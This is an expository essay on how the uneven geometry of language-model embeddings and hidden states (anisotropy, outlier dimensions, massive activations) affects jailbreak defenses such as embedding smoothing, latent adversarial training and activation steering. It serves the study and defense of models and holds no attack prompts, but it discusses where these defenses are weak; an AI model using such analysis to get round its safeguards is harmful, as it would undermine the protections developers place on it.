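# Does the uneven geometry of language-model representations weaken noise-based and latent-space defenses?

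## Embeddings, hidden states and the defenses that perturb them

A large language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and transforms these vectors layer by layer to assign a probability to every possible next token. Each vector is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The points share a common offset and spread much further in some directions than in others. This unevenness is called anisotropy.

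Anisotropy matters for security because several defenses work by perturbing the vectors, during training or while the model runs. Most of these defenses guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests its developers trained it to refuse. They also tend to treat all directions of the space as interchangeable, although the vectors are spread unevenly across them.

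### From token to output

When a language model processes the token "bank" in a prompt about a river, it first looks up a stored vector, the embedding, which is the same in every sentence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, as adding to a running sum that starts with the embedding and is called the residual stream. An attention layer adds information from other positions (here, from "river"), then a feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each position separately and adds its result. GPT-3 has 96 of these pairs of layers. The value of the residual stream at one position and one depth is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the last position's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these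 scores give the probabilities for the next token.

This architecture has no preferred axis. One could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. But training need not preserve this symmetry. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings of larger models were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. The architecture alone gives good reason to perturb all directions equally, but measurements of trained models weaken that reason.

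One more step matters for any perturbation. In the common "pre-norm" layout, which *MXNorm* (2026) sets out, the model rescales the vector just before each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. The usual method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for an older procedure that also subtracted the average of the coordinates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use it. For a vector x with n coordinates,

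RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and γ is a list of learned gains, one per coordinate. When all gains are 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13), because the division removes length and keeps direction. Every output then lies on a sphere of radius √n. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) notes that this is exactly true only at the start of training. As the gains move away from 1, the outputs drift off the sphere, and the model amplifies some coordinates more than others.

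A perturbation's length alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A push straight along the hidden state leaves the next layer's input unchanged, although it stays in the running sum and dilutes what later layers add. A sideways push turns the hidden state, and the angle is smaller when the hidden state is longer. For example, a push of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 100 by about 0.6 degrees. Hidden states typically grow longer with depth, as *GeoNorm* (2026) notes, so noise of a fixed size becomes relatively weaker in later layers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found a similar pattern in behavior. In all ten instruction-tuned models it tested, scrambling the direction of part of the hidden state early in the network, while preserving that part's length, did far more harm than shrinking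 it.

### Measuring an uneven cloud

The terms used to describe uneven geometry are easiest to learn in two dimensions. Suppose a model produced four hidden states, (14, 9), (6, 1), (11, 4) and (9, 6). The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the first has length √277, about 16.6. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Every pair in this example scores above 0.9, so the four vectors are nearly alike by this measure.

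Their mean is (10, 5). Subtracting it leaves (4, 4), (−4, −4), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and every pair then has a cosine similarity of either 0 or −1. The high scores came from the shared offset and carried almost no information about how the points differ from one another. The covariance matrix records those differences. It holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Averaged over the four points, both variances are 8.5 and the covariance is 7.5.

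The cloud is far from round, although neither coordinate looks unusual on its own. Its principal directions, the perpendicular axes along which the variation is uncorrelated, are the two diagonals. The variance is 16 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so the standard deviations are 4 and 1.

Whitening removes the difference. It expresses each centered point in coordinates along the principal directions and divides each coordinate by the standard deviation in that direction, which is 4 along the long diagonal and 1 across it. All four points are then about 1.41 from the center, and the variance is 1 in every direction. Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance measured after whitening. For a point x, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, the distance from the mean is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). A step of length 4 from the mean along the long diagonal has a Mahalanobis length of 1, which is typical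 for this cloud, but the same step across the diagonal has a Mahalanobis length of 4 and ends far outside the data.

### Three families of defense

Noise-and-vote defenses run the model on many randomly disturbed copies of an input and take the majority answer, in the hope that an attack tuned to one exact input will fail once that input is disturbed. The standard form, randomized smoothing, comes from image classification. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) defined the smoothed classifier's answer at x as the class that the original classifier most often returns for x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with covariance σ²I. Because I is the identity matrix, the noise has the same variance in every direction and no correlations, and σ is the same for every input. The method guarantees that no perturbation within a certain distance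 of x, called the certified radius, can change the smoothed classifier's answer. This radius is the same in every direction, so the guaranteed region is a ball. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to jailbreaks, though without a guarantee. Their defense, RESTA, makes ten noisy copies of the user's token embeddings, leaves the system prompt unchanged, and lets the copies vote on each of the first 20 tokens of the reply. Its baseline setting uses Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction.

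In latent adversarial training (LAT), an inner search looks for the small change to a model's hidden states that does most to bring out a bad behavior, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights so that it behaves well despite that change. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used LAT against jailbreaks, backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on a bad behavior) and the relearning of knowledge that developers had tried to remove. Their search follows the gradient toward a specific harmful completion, and whenever the perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, the search moves it back to the nearest point where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In the jailbreak experiments, they perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit at each. These limits can account for differences between layers, but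 within a layer, ε limits the perturbation's length equally in every direction. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) applies the same idea to the input embeddings.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen vector to the hidden states at run time. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream at some layer. Later work usually averages over many prompts on each side. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) steered three models toward their default assistant character to counter jailbreaks that ask a model to play a villain. Those jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time without steering, and steering reduced the rate significantly. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses a steering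 vector against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model fetches through its tools. It edits every token of that material, harmless or not, with some loss of usefulness. Steering favors one direction, but it adds the same vector to every hidden state, regardless of where that state lies relative to the others or how little the states vary along that direction.

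The phrase "uniform noise" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. It can describe the distribution of each random number. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which adds noise to improve fine-tuning rather than as a defense, draws every entry of the noise vector from the uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 and then scales the whole vector. Among defense papers, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) compares smoothing with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions. "Uniform" can also mean equally strong in all directions, for which the unambiguous word is isotropic, and only this meaning matters for the question of uneven geometry. The two properties are independent, since Gaussian noise can be isotropic and noise from uniform distributions can be strongly anisotropic if the intervals differ in width.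 NEFTune's noise is uniform in both senses, with equal variance in every direction.

### The worry, and the questions inside it

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the vectors of three early language models occupy a narrow cone, so two randomly chosen words tend to point in similar directions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model has 4,096 coordinates and nearly all meaningful variation runs along 40 principal directions. Isotropic noise then puts, on average, about 1 percent of its squared length into those 40. The other 99 percent falls in directions where ordinary text barely varies and nobody attacks, so it may spoil the model's answers without disrupting the attack. Adversarial training that limits perturbations to a ball of radius ε would be too weak along the 40 directions that matter to an attacker, where natural texts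 differ by many times ε, and too strong along the rest. A fixed steering vector would push hidden states outside the region that ordinary text occupies.

This argument holds only if the directions in which the data vary are also those to which the output is sensitive and in which an attacker can push by choosing text. Covariance measures only how the data vary. A model's output may barely change along a high-variance direction yet change sharply after a small step along a low-variance one. Jailbreak prompts are also often unusual enough as text that their hidden states could fall outside the usual range. The concern has to be tested separately for each family of defenses.

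Whether isotropic noise acts in the wrong directions depends on the attack. In the four-point example, isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 2 is half the natural spread along the long diagonal and twice the natural spread across it. It would barely affect an attack that moves the state a long way along the diagonal, but it would overwhelm one that relies on a short step across it. Reshaping the noise to match the data, with the same total variance, gives standard deviations of about 2.7 and 0.7, which strengthens the defense against the long move and weakens it against the short one. Hase and colleagues were similarly concerned that strong isotropic noise may disrupt an embedding's direction and with it the meaning, and they tested alternatives such as noise that changes only the embedding's length. But those alternatives follow each embedding's own direction, not the spread of the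 data.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) limits perturbations by length, which may be a poor measure of harm because perturbations of equal length can have very different effects. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned hidden states toward various directions while holding their length fixed. By one measure of change in the output, the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least. This is less of a problem for LAT than for random noise, because LAT searches for the worst direction within its length limit and can find the sensitive ones without knowing them in advance. But the length limit doesn't ensure that any prompt could produce the perturbation LAT finds. If none could, the training hardens the model against a threat that does not exist and may leave it less protected against real ones.

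*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, steering with a fixed vector almost surely produces a state that no prompt can reproduce exactly. Prompts form a countable set, so the states they can reach are isolated points in a continuous space, and nearly any shift misses them all. Because this is true of small shifts as well as large ones, the theorem is a weak guide to how much damage steering does. Distance from the model's usual activations is a more useful guide. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations lie near a thin curved surface and that the rest of the network decodes them less reliably the further steering moves them from it. A defense can also make its push depend on the state. *The Assistant Axis* tested activation capping, which raises a state's component along the assistant direction to a threshold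 if it has fallen below, and otherwise changes nothing. The threshold that worked best was the 25th percentile of the values measured in the model's own responses.

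## Measurements of the cone and the outlier dimensions

Evidence for the narrow cone first came from average similarities between word vectors. Ethayarajh ran sentences from a collection of sentence-similarity tasks through ELMo, an older recurrent network, and through BERT and GPT-2, two transformers with twelve layers each, then drew 1,000 word vectors at random from every layer and averaged the cosine similarity between them. The average would be 0 if the vectors had no preferred direction.

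In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between unrelated words was about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8. It then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12, so their vectors pointed almost the same way. BERT and ELMo also grew more anisotropic with depth, although the average was much higher in BERT's next-to-last layer than in its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each vector from a word's spelling alone, stayed near 0.

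When the average similarity between random words is high, other similarity scores have to be compared with it. If random words score 0.99, two uses of the same word that score 0.95 are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a random-word baseline from the other measurements. With that correction, uses of the same word grew less alike in higher layers. The best single direction explained, on average, less than 5 percent of the variation among a word's vectors, so context moved the vectors in many directions even inside the cone.

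### A few coordinates carry the average

Cosine similarity is a sum of one contribution from each coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these contributions over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They used four transformers with 768 coordinates per vector and two older methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, that give each word one fixed vector. They then deleted the coordinate that contributed most and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates could explain.

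| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | 12% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | over 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 99% |

In these transformer layers, one coordinate out of 768 supplied at least two-thirds of the average similarity. GPT-2's top coordinate had a large and fairly steady value, which raised all the similarities by a similar amount, so deleting it left most of the differences between pairs intact. Deleting the top three coordinates did not, and the explained share fell to 23 percent. BERT's top coordinate, by contrast, varied so much from token to token that it largely determined which pairs were similar.

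Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy comes from a few "rogue" dimensions rather than the whole space, and that the values in these dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025), Puccetti and colleagues found in 2022 that the extreme coordinates in BERT's hidden layers also tend to be larger for more frequent input tokens, though less so in later layers. Position, punctuation and frequency have little to do with a token's meaning, which helps explain why similarities between BERT or GPT-2 vectors matched human judgments of word similarity better after Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and spread.

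### Four kinds of unevenness

A single cosine figure can mix a common offset, variance that decays fast from one principal direction to the next, outlier dimensions and massive activations. The offset alone can produce a high score, as the earlier four-point example showed, and a short derivation gives the size of the effect. Write two random vectors as x = μ + z and y = μ + w, where μ is the mean of the cloud and the deviations z and w are independent and average to zero. The product x·y then averages |μ|², because every term that contains a deviation averages out. The squared length of a vector averages |μ|² + T, where T is the total variance, summed over all coordinates. If the vectors have similar lengths,

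average cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + T).

The average cosine can make a perfectly round cloud look like a narrow cone and a line look isotropic. A cloud in 1,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 in every direction has T = 1,000, and if its center is 100 from the origin, its average cosine is 10,000 / 11,000, or about 0.91. If a cloud is centered on the origin and all its points lie on a single line, half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of −1, so the average is 0.

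In a real model, a single coordinate can produce such an offset. In XLNet's last layer, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate with a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The formula would give an average cosine of 0.99 if that coordinate never varied, and a lower value if it did. The average of 0.6 that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's layers 2 through 8 requires only a much smaller offset, with the squared length of the mean equal to 1.5 times the total variance.

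Measuring how quickly variance falls off across directions requires subtracting the mean first. In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measured the share of variance along the top principal direction. In decoders, the GPT-like models that predict the next token, this share was highest in the middle layers. It varied less across the layers of encoders such as BERT. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in five open decoders with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used IsoScore, which runs from 0 when a few directions hold all the variance to 1 when every direction holds the same amount. IsoScore peaked in the middle layers and then dropped sharply.

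The two studies sampled different tokens, which may explain why their results conflict. Razzhigaev and colleagues used running Wikipedia text. Coskun and colleagues used only the last token of multiple-choice questions, which excluded the first token, where massive activations usually occur. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 10,000 in one coordinate, and the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 10,000 across all coordinates. The rare value adds about 100,000 to the variance, so that coordinate holds about 91 percent of the total. The average cosine between tokens hardly changes, because only about one pair in 500 includes such a token. Noise shaped to this covariance would go almost entirely into that one coordinate, even though its values are ordinary for 999 tokens in 1,000.

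Unlike the other kinds of unevenness, outlier dimensions depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the space leaves the average cosine and the variance along each principal direction unchanged, but it spreads an outlier over many coordinates. Macocco and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier only if its typical value, over 50,000 text fragments, ranks among the most extreme 1 percent of all values in the layer. By that definition, the last layers of eight models had between 4 and 36 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. Massive activations are fewer and far larger, and they appear only at particular tokens.

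### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

According to one account, the cone is a by-product of rare tokens. Each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others. A rare token is almost never correct, so training repeatedly pushes its vector in the same direction, and the vectors of rare tokens drift together. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, described uneven token frequency as the agreed origin of outlier dimensions.

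Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, challenged this account with models that should have no rare-word problem. They measured average cosine in models that process characters or bytes, and every one was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The two that used only characters or bytes for both input and prediction scored higher than the rest. Speech transformers had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. An untrained transformer layer also slightly raised the similarity of its input vectors. As Godey and colleagues increased a common offset added to that layer's input, its attention became more concentrated on a few positions. They suggested that training may favor such sharp attention and that the offset comes with it, but they left open which causes which.

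Exceptions that Godey and colleagues found weaken the claim that anisotropy is inherent. One vision transformer, MiT, was isotropic throughout, and another, ViT, scored low in every layer. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested were also isotropic, so the effect isn't common to all neural networks. High cosines aren't unique to attention, since *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model built on a different mechanism. Anisotropy therefore looks more like a tendency that depends on the data and the training than a fixed consequence of the architecture.

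Godey and colleagues also argued that drift cannot be the general explanation, because in several models the length of the mean vector did not track the average cosine across layers. This is a weak test because, by the offset formula, the cosine depends on the mean relative to the spread. If both grow with depth, the mean can lengthen while the cosine stays the same or falls. The average cosine over all pairs (counting each vector with itself) equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so a high average cosine always implies a shared direction. How training produces that direction remains in dispute.

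Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, looked for the cause of anisotropy in training. At successive stages of training, they fitted a small set of directions to a model's activations and compared them with the gradients, the signals used to adjust the network. The gradients were stronger and more uneven along those directions than along control sets of the same size, so training may amplify the directions in which the activations already vary. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 decoders, the embeddings of common tokens also moved less during training than those of rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5. This link between frequency and movement was weak or absent in EuroBERT, an encoder trained on deliberately balanced languages.

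### Round clusters in an uneven cloud

Language-model vectors can be uneven overall but isotropic within separate clusters, as Cai and colleagues reported in 2021. Isotropy within clusters is known as local isotropy. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) tested methods that force the whole space to be more isotropic and questioned their usefulness. It interpreted its results as indirect support for the idea that transformers already benefit from local isotropy.

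Local isotropy would matter a great deal for a defense. If hidden states formed two round clusters far apart, most of the total variance would lie along the line between their centers, so noise shaped to the overall covariance would be strongest along that line. But within each cluster the states would vary equally in every direction, so equal noise would suit them better. Shaping noise therefore requires choosing the scale at which to measure covariance, such as within a cluster or across all the states.

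The degree of local isotropy depends on how it is measured. Subtracting a cluster's mean brings its average cosine close to 0 almost regardless of the cluster's shape, as it did for the points on a line. A low average cosine after centering therefore cannot show that the variance within a cluster is spread evenly across directions. Godey and colleagues cite a finding that removing the common mean makes language-model vectors nearly isotropic, and the same caution applies to it.

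### Input embeddings of current models

Most of these measurements come from small, older models. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) compared the input embedding tables of six newer models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
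| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan described GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. That figure is the ratio of the lengths of their mean embeddings, 21.99 to 0.35. It leaves out SmolLM2, the smallest model, and including it lowers the ratio to about 10. The length of the mean is also a poor measure of anisotropy because it depends on how long the embeddings are. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is among the less anisotropic models in the table. Under the offset formula, a mean of length 22 and a cosine of 0.05 imply embeddings with a typical length of nearly 100, against about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B, so GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings are very long and their offset is modest relative to that length.

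Five of the six models average 0.13 or less, so their input embeddings, which RESTA and continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturb, do not form a narrow cone. The low scores rule out a large common offset in these five models, but the variance could still be uneven. The difference in embedding length between models may be a more immediate problem for these defenses. Noise with a total length of 1 would be as large as a typical embedding in Llama-3.2-1B but about a hundredth as large as one in GPT-OSS-120B.

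### Massive activations and attention sinks

Extreme values remain common in the hidden states of current models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran about 19.5 million tokens of text through 24 versions of open models from eight families. They used a standard test that counts an activation as massive if it is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median value at the same token. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one massive activation. Each model's largest value ranged from just over 100 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to nearly 700,000 in Gemma-3-27B.

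Size alone does not predict the peak. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size that sends each token through only a few of its feed-forward blocks, reached 1,512. But gpt-oss-20b has the same design and reached 43,008, so the design does not guarantee low values. A model with large values can still fail the test. Qwen2.5-1.5B peaked at 7,968 but failed because the median at the same token was 13.9, a ratio of only about 570.

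Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, write enormous values into a few coordinates at a few tokens. The residual stream carries these values through most of the network. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62.

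The early feed-forward block works as an amplifier for one direction. For the affected tokens, its output in a massive coordinate k is roughly

λₖ (s·h)²,

where h is the normalized hidden state, s is a direction of length 1 and λₖ is a very large number for that coordinate. The square makes the output grow quickly as h turns toward s. Because the massive coordinates share almost the same s, they shoot up together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. Most tokens point elsewhere and show no such jump.

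Normalization then turns the extreme token's hidden state into a nearly constant vector. If a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 10,000 and the rest around 1, its root mean square is about 156. RMSNorm (with all gains equal to 1) therefore reduces the large coordinate to 64 and the others to less than 0.01, so the next layer receives nearly the same input whatever the rest of the vector contained. Attention heads can learn to attend to this fixed vector, which makes the token an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, a sink can take the weight when no other token is useful.

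Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in several model families, massive activations emerged in a single layer, where normalization and the feed-forward block together enlarged the token's values several hundredfold, and attention sinks began in the next layer. Sun and colleagues showed that the sinks do not require massive activations, although this order suggests that the activations cause them. When they suppressed the activations by changing the normalization, the sinks remained. They could suppress either the activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text.

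*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on why the values persist. In the four models examined, later blocks give massive coordinates unusually little weight in their inputs but keep adding to them in their outputs. This low input weight appeared earlier in training than the feed-forward amplifier, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues dispute that amplification is the main cause. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Sun and colleagues explain how the values jump, while Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explain why the middle layers preserve them.

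### Useful information in outlier dimensions

A defense that removes outlier dimensions can make some language models less accurate. Macocco and colleagues set the last-layer outlier dimensions to zero and measured how accurately each model predicted the next word after a 100-word passage. Accuracy fell from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in Qwen-14B and from 49.2 to 41.8 percent in Llama-8B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

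In most of the models, the outlier dimensions favored common words. When all last-layer dimensions except its 36 outliers were set to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for about 15,000 of the 50,000 passages. Those 36 dimensions contributed about as much to the scores of common words as the other 5,084 combined. Common words are a sensible default guess, so the outliers have a function, though a crude one. When a rarer word fits, the other dimensions outweigh them.

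Rudman and colleagues found that a single dimension can hold more specific information after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and then tried to classify each text using only its value in the dimension with the highest variance. In GPT-2, this was on average only 2.85 percent less accurate than using the full model, and on the film reviews the two were almost equal (91.7 against 91.8 percent). The loss was much larger in BERT (16 percent) and RoBERTa (19 percent). Finding the information in one dimension doesn't prove that the model relies on it, and the same approach might fail on tasks with more than two answers.

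Coskun and colleagues provide causal evidence that uneven variance can also be useful. The sharp drop in evenness they found coincided with the hidden states separating into groups by answer. In Qwen3-8B, answers read directly from the hidden state were right 33 percent of the time just before the drop and 96 percent just after. When they intervened to keep the variance more even, the groups did not form properly and accuracy fell significantly.

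Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each dimension in turn, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and concluded that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity do not dominate the model's behavior. Their result rules out a dimension's share of the cosine as a measure of its importance. Despite the apparent conflict, it is compatible with the losses that Macocco and colleagues found, because a dimension can matter far more than the average one and still matter much less than a 76 percent share of the cosine would suggest.

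### Large values and large effects

None of these measurements shows how much a small perturbation matters, not even the experiments that delete outlier dimensions. Deleting an outlier dimension sets a very large value to zero, which changes the hidden state much more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate does. Comparing the two therefore mixes the size of the change with the model's sensitivity to it. Noise changes every coordinate by a similar amount, so its effect could follow a different pattern.

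In the layers with the least weight on massive coordinates, the part of attention that extracts content from a token gave them only about 30 to 40 percent of the average squared weight, by the measure Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used. A unit of noise in one of these coordinates should therefore have less direct effect in those layers than the same noise in other coordinates, even though massive coordinates hold the largest values in the model. At the extreme token, normalization would shrink the noise further, by a factor of 156 in the example above. Both predictions concern single components, and later layers may dampen or amplify the change, so measuring the effect on the output requires experiments that perturb the hidden state and record the output.

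## What the mathematics says about equal noise in an uneven space

Some effects of noise on unevenly distributed hidden states follow from geometry alone. Suppose a model's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, with a variance of 100 along each of ten principal directions and 0.1 along each of the other 4,086. The total variance is about 1,409, and the ten directions account for 71 percent of it. A defense then adds isotropic Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every direction.

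### Where equal noise goes

The d coordinates of the noise vector ε are independent, each with mean 0 and variance σ². The squared length of ε is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so

average ‖ε‖² = dσ², and therefore ‖ε‖ ≈ σ√d.

In the example, the noise has a length of about √4,096, or 64. The squared length has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), about 91, so nearly every sample has a length between 62 and 66. The noisy copies of a state therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and almost none lie close to it.

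Isotropic noise has the same distribution in any rotated set of axes, so the noise inside any k-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of kσ², which is k/d of the total. The ten high-variance directions therefore receive 10/4,096 of the total, or 0.24 percent.

The noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of σ, however many other directions there are, so the small share in the ten directions does not mean that the noise there is diluted. The other 99.76 percent of the noise holds the defense back, because the damage it may do limits how large σ can be. The noise is a tenth of the natural spread in the ten directions and more than three times the natural spread in each of the others. A typical clean state has a Mahalanobis distance of 64 from the mean, and a typical noisy one has a distance of about 212. Cohen and colleagues similarly observed that noisy images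 hardly overlap with natural ones in high dimensions, so they trained their classifiers on noisy images. If a model's later layers ignored the 4,086 weak directions, the noise there would do no harm.

Shaped noise spreads the same total energy across directions in proportion to the data's variance in each. The total of 4,096 is about 2.91 times the data's total variance, so the noise has a variance of 291 in each of the ten high-variance directions and 0.29 in each of the others. Its standard deviation is 1.7 times the data's in every direction. Even this noise moves states well outside the data, to a Mahalanobis distance of about 127.

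| Standard deviation | Each of the ten directions | Each of the other 4,086 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 0.32 |
| Equal noise | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped noise | 17.1 | 0.54 |

### The offset and the angle

The example so far has no common offset. Adding the same vector μ to every state doesn't change the covariance or the distances between states, and the gap between a clean state and its noisy copy is still ε. The narrow cone therefore doesn't affect any calculation that uses only distances.

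Normalization makes the offset matter, because RMSNorm removes length and keeps direction. The noise has a component of only about σ along the hidden state h, so nearly all of it is perpendicular to h. It turns the state by an angle θ given by

tan θ ≈ σ√d / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ ≈ √(‖μ‖² + T),

and T is the total variance. Without an offset, a typical state is 37.5 long and the noise turns it by about 60 degrees. With an offset of length 100, the state is 107 long and the same noise turns it by only 31 degrees.

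But the offset also shrinks the angles between different texts. Two typical states are about 90 degrees apart without the offset and about 29 degrees apart with it (an average cosine of 0.88). The ratio of the noise angle to the angle between texts rises from two-thirds to slightly more than one. A narrow cone makes noise look weak when measured in degrees, but the noise is no weaker relative to the differences between texts that the model has to detect.

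### What the guarantee assumes

Randomized smoothing turns the votes of noisy copies into a certificate. Consider a classifier with two possible answers, such as "harmful" and "harmless," and suppose that a share p of the noisy copies of x, more than half, receives the first. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a Gaussian distribution lies. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. With more than two answers, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the leading answer and the runner-up.

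The proof is based on the worst case for a fixed attack δ. Of all the classifiers that give the first answer a share p of the votes at x, the one that loses the most votes at x + δ divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Only the part of the noise that runs along δ then affects the vote, and this part is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For the vote share at x to be p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving toward it by ‖δ‖ reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until the attack reaches the boundary.

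This argument does not depend on the data's covariance or the number of dimensions, and it holds for any classifier. Anisotropy therefore cannot make the certificate false. In the running example, a vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28 regardless of the shape of the data cloud. The noise is about 50 times as long as the perturbations it certifies against, which is possible because only the noise's component along the attack direction matters.

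Anisotropy can still make the certificate small or useless, because it affects p. If noise in the low-variance directions scrambles the model's answers, p falls toward one half and the radius toward zero. Strong noise can also cause the opposite failure, which is harder to notice, by pushing every input to the same default answer. The vote share is then high and the radius is large and valid, but the answer no longer depends on the input. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, saw a face classifier collapse to "no smile" in this way under strong isotropic noise.

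Cohen and colleagues also proved that the ball cannot be enlarged without more information, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. Raising σ gives a larger radius only if the leading answer keeps enough of the votes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, their smoothed classifier's standard accuracy fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1.

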